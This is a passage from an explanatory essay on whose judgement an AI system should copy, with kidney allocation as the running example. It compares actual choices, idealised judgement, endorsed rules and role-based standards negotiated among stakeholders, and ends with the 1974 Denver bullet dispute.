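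Modelling each person may also take too much data. To reduce the amount needed, the researchers propose starting with narrow tasks and asking people to describe their reasoning.

### Which judgement should the system copy?

"The way people judge" can mean several things. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI allocates kidneys as the doctor would when "calm and rested". Such an AI would not copy the doctor's decisions at the end of a night shift. This table applies three possible targets to the kidney pair, using an invented doctor.

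| Target | The doctor's judgement | Evidence the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor does | Late in a shift, looks only at life-years and chooses A | Choices under ordinary working conditions |
| What the doctor would do with time and information | Reads everything, gives more weight to the longer wait and chooses B | Repeated, unhurried choices with the relevant facts |
| What the doctor would endorse as a rule | Thinks that a lottery should decide close cases | Opinions about possible rules and their results |

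A model could match any one of these targets and still get the other two wrong. Most experiments on preference elicitation record the first target, or a survey version of it, while most arguments for copying people are based on the second or third.

The axioms behind the two-stage model describe an ideal process, which Cousins and colleagues define as one people would prefer to follow if nothing constrained them, or one that reflects people's view of what should be done. They leave open whether the model matches that ideal or the process people actually use, but they fit it to ordinary survey choices, which include people's mistakes.

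The axioms keep some of those mistakes out of the model. If a respondent tends to choose whichever patient is on the left, the model can't represent the habit, because its predictions can't depend on the order of the patients. It therefore matches the respondent's behaviour less closely but is a better guide to the decision. But the axioms don't limit how much weight a feature can have, so the model will reproduce a prejudice against obese patients as readily as a concern for patients' children.

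Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe a more general form of this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. They argue that algorithms often predict behaviour when their designers want to learn about the mental state behind it. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to know what people like, and people can click without thinking. An algorithm trained on a radiologist's diagnoses predicts what the radiologist will say at that moment, when a hospital would prefer the radiologist's considered opinion. The designers therefore need to infer an unrecorded mental state from the behaviour.

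Another reason to study how people decide is to correct for their mistakes. Suppose a doctor starts to ignore waiting time after 40 cases. A researcher who models the effect of tiredness can remove it and estimate what the doctor would have chosen when fresh. The system needs an accurate description of the tired doctor's decisions, but it doesn't have to copy them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a researcher can't identify mistakes from choices alone, so the researcher also has to ask the doctor or compare the choices with some made after a rest.

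Idealised judgement, the judgement people would reach with enough time and information, is hard to define. "Enough" could mean ten minutes with a medical file or a month of talking to patients on dialysis, and these might lead to different views. If people construct their preferences as they answer, there may be no single judgement that they would all reach, or even one that the same person would always reach. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups the same facts in different orders and seeing whether their answers converge.

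Asking people whether they endorse a rule avoids having to guess what they would think in other circumstances. It also lets them reject their own habits. For example, a hiring manager who learns that they have been favouring elite universities can endorse a rule that does not. However, people may approve of a rule that sounds fair and then object when they see whom it rejects, so they should see its results in particular cases before they decide.

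### Rules for a role

A rule that one doctor sincerely endorses may still be wrong for a hospital, because patients who need the same organ have a claim to the same rule. If each doctor had an AI that faithfully copied their judgment, whether patient A or patient B received the kidney could depend on which doctor's AI was in use. An editor's AI assistant, by contrast, can reasonably follow the editor's taste.

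In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue against making anyone's preferences the target. They think an AI system should follow normative standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a kidney allocation system, that would include patients, donors and doctors. A study of how doctors choose could inform the negotiation without deciding its outcome, for example by showing that many doctors ignore a feature that patients consider important.

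Negotiation has problems of its own. Somebody has to decide who takes part, and the participants' opinions may be as unstable and sensitive to wording as survey answers. A general standard such as "treat patients fairly" also doesn't settle the choice between A and B, so the parties still need to agree on how to apply it.

Dawes describes a 1974 dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. The police wanted one that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the experts rate each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. All the parties accepted the resulting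 choice, which stopped attackers more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders.

Nobody had to copy the reasoning of a police chief or a protester to reach that decision. But the parties were fortunate that one bullet was better than the old one on every criterion. When there is only one kidney, any weights people agree on will leave either A or B without a transplant.
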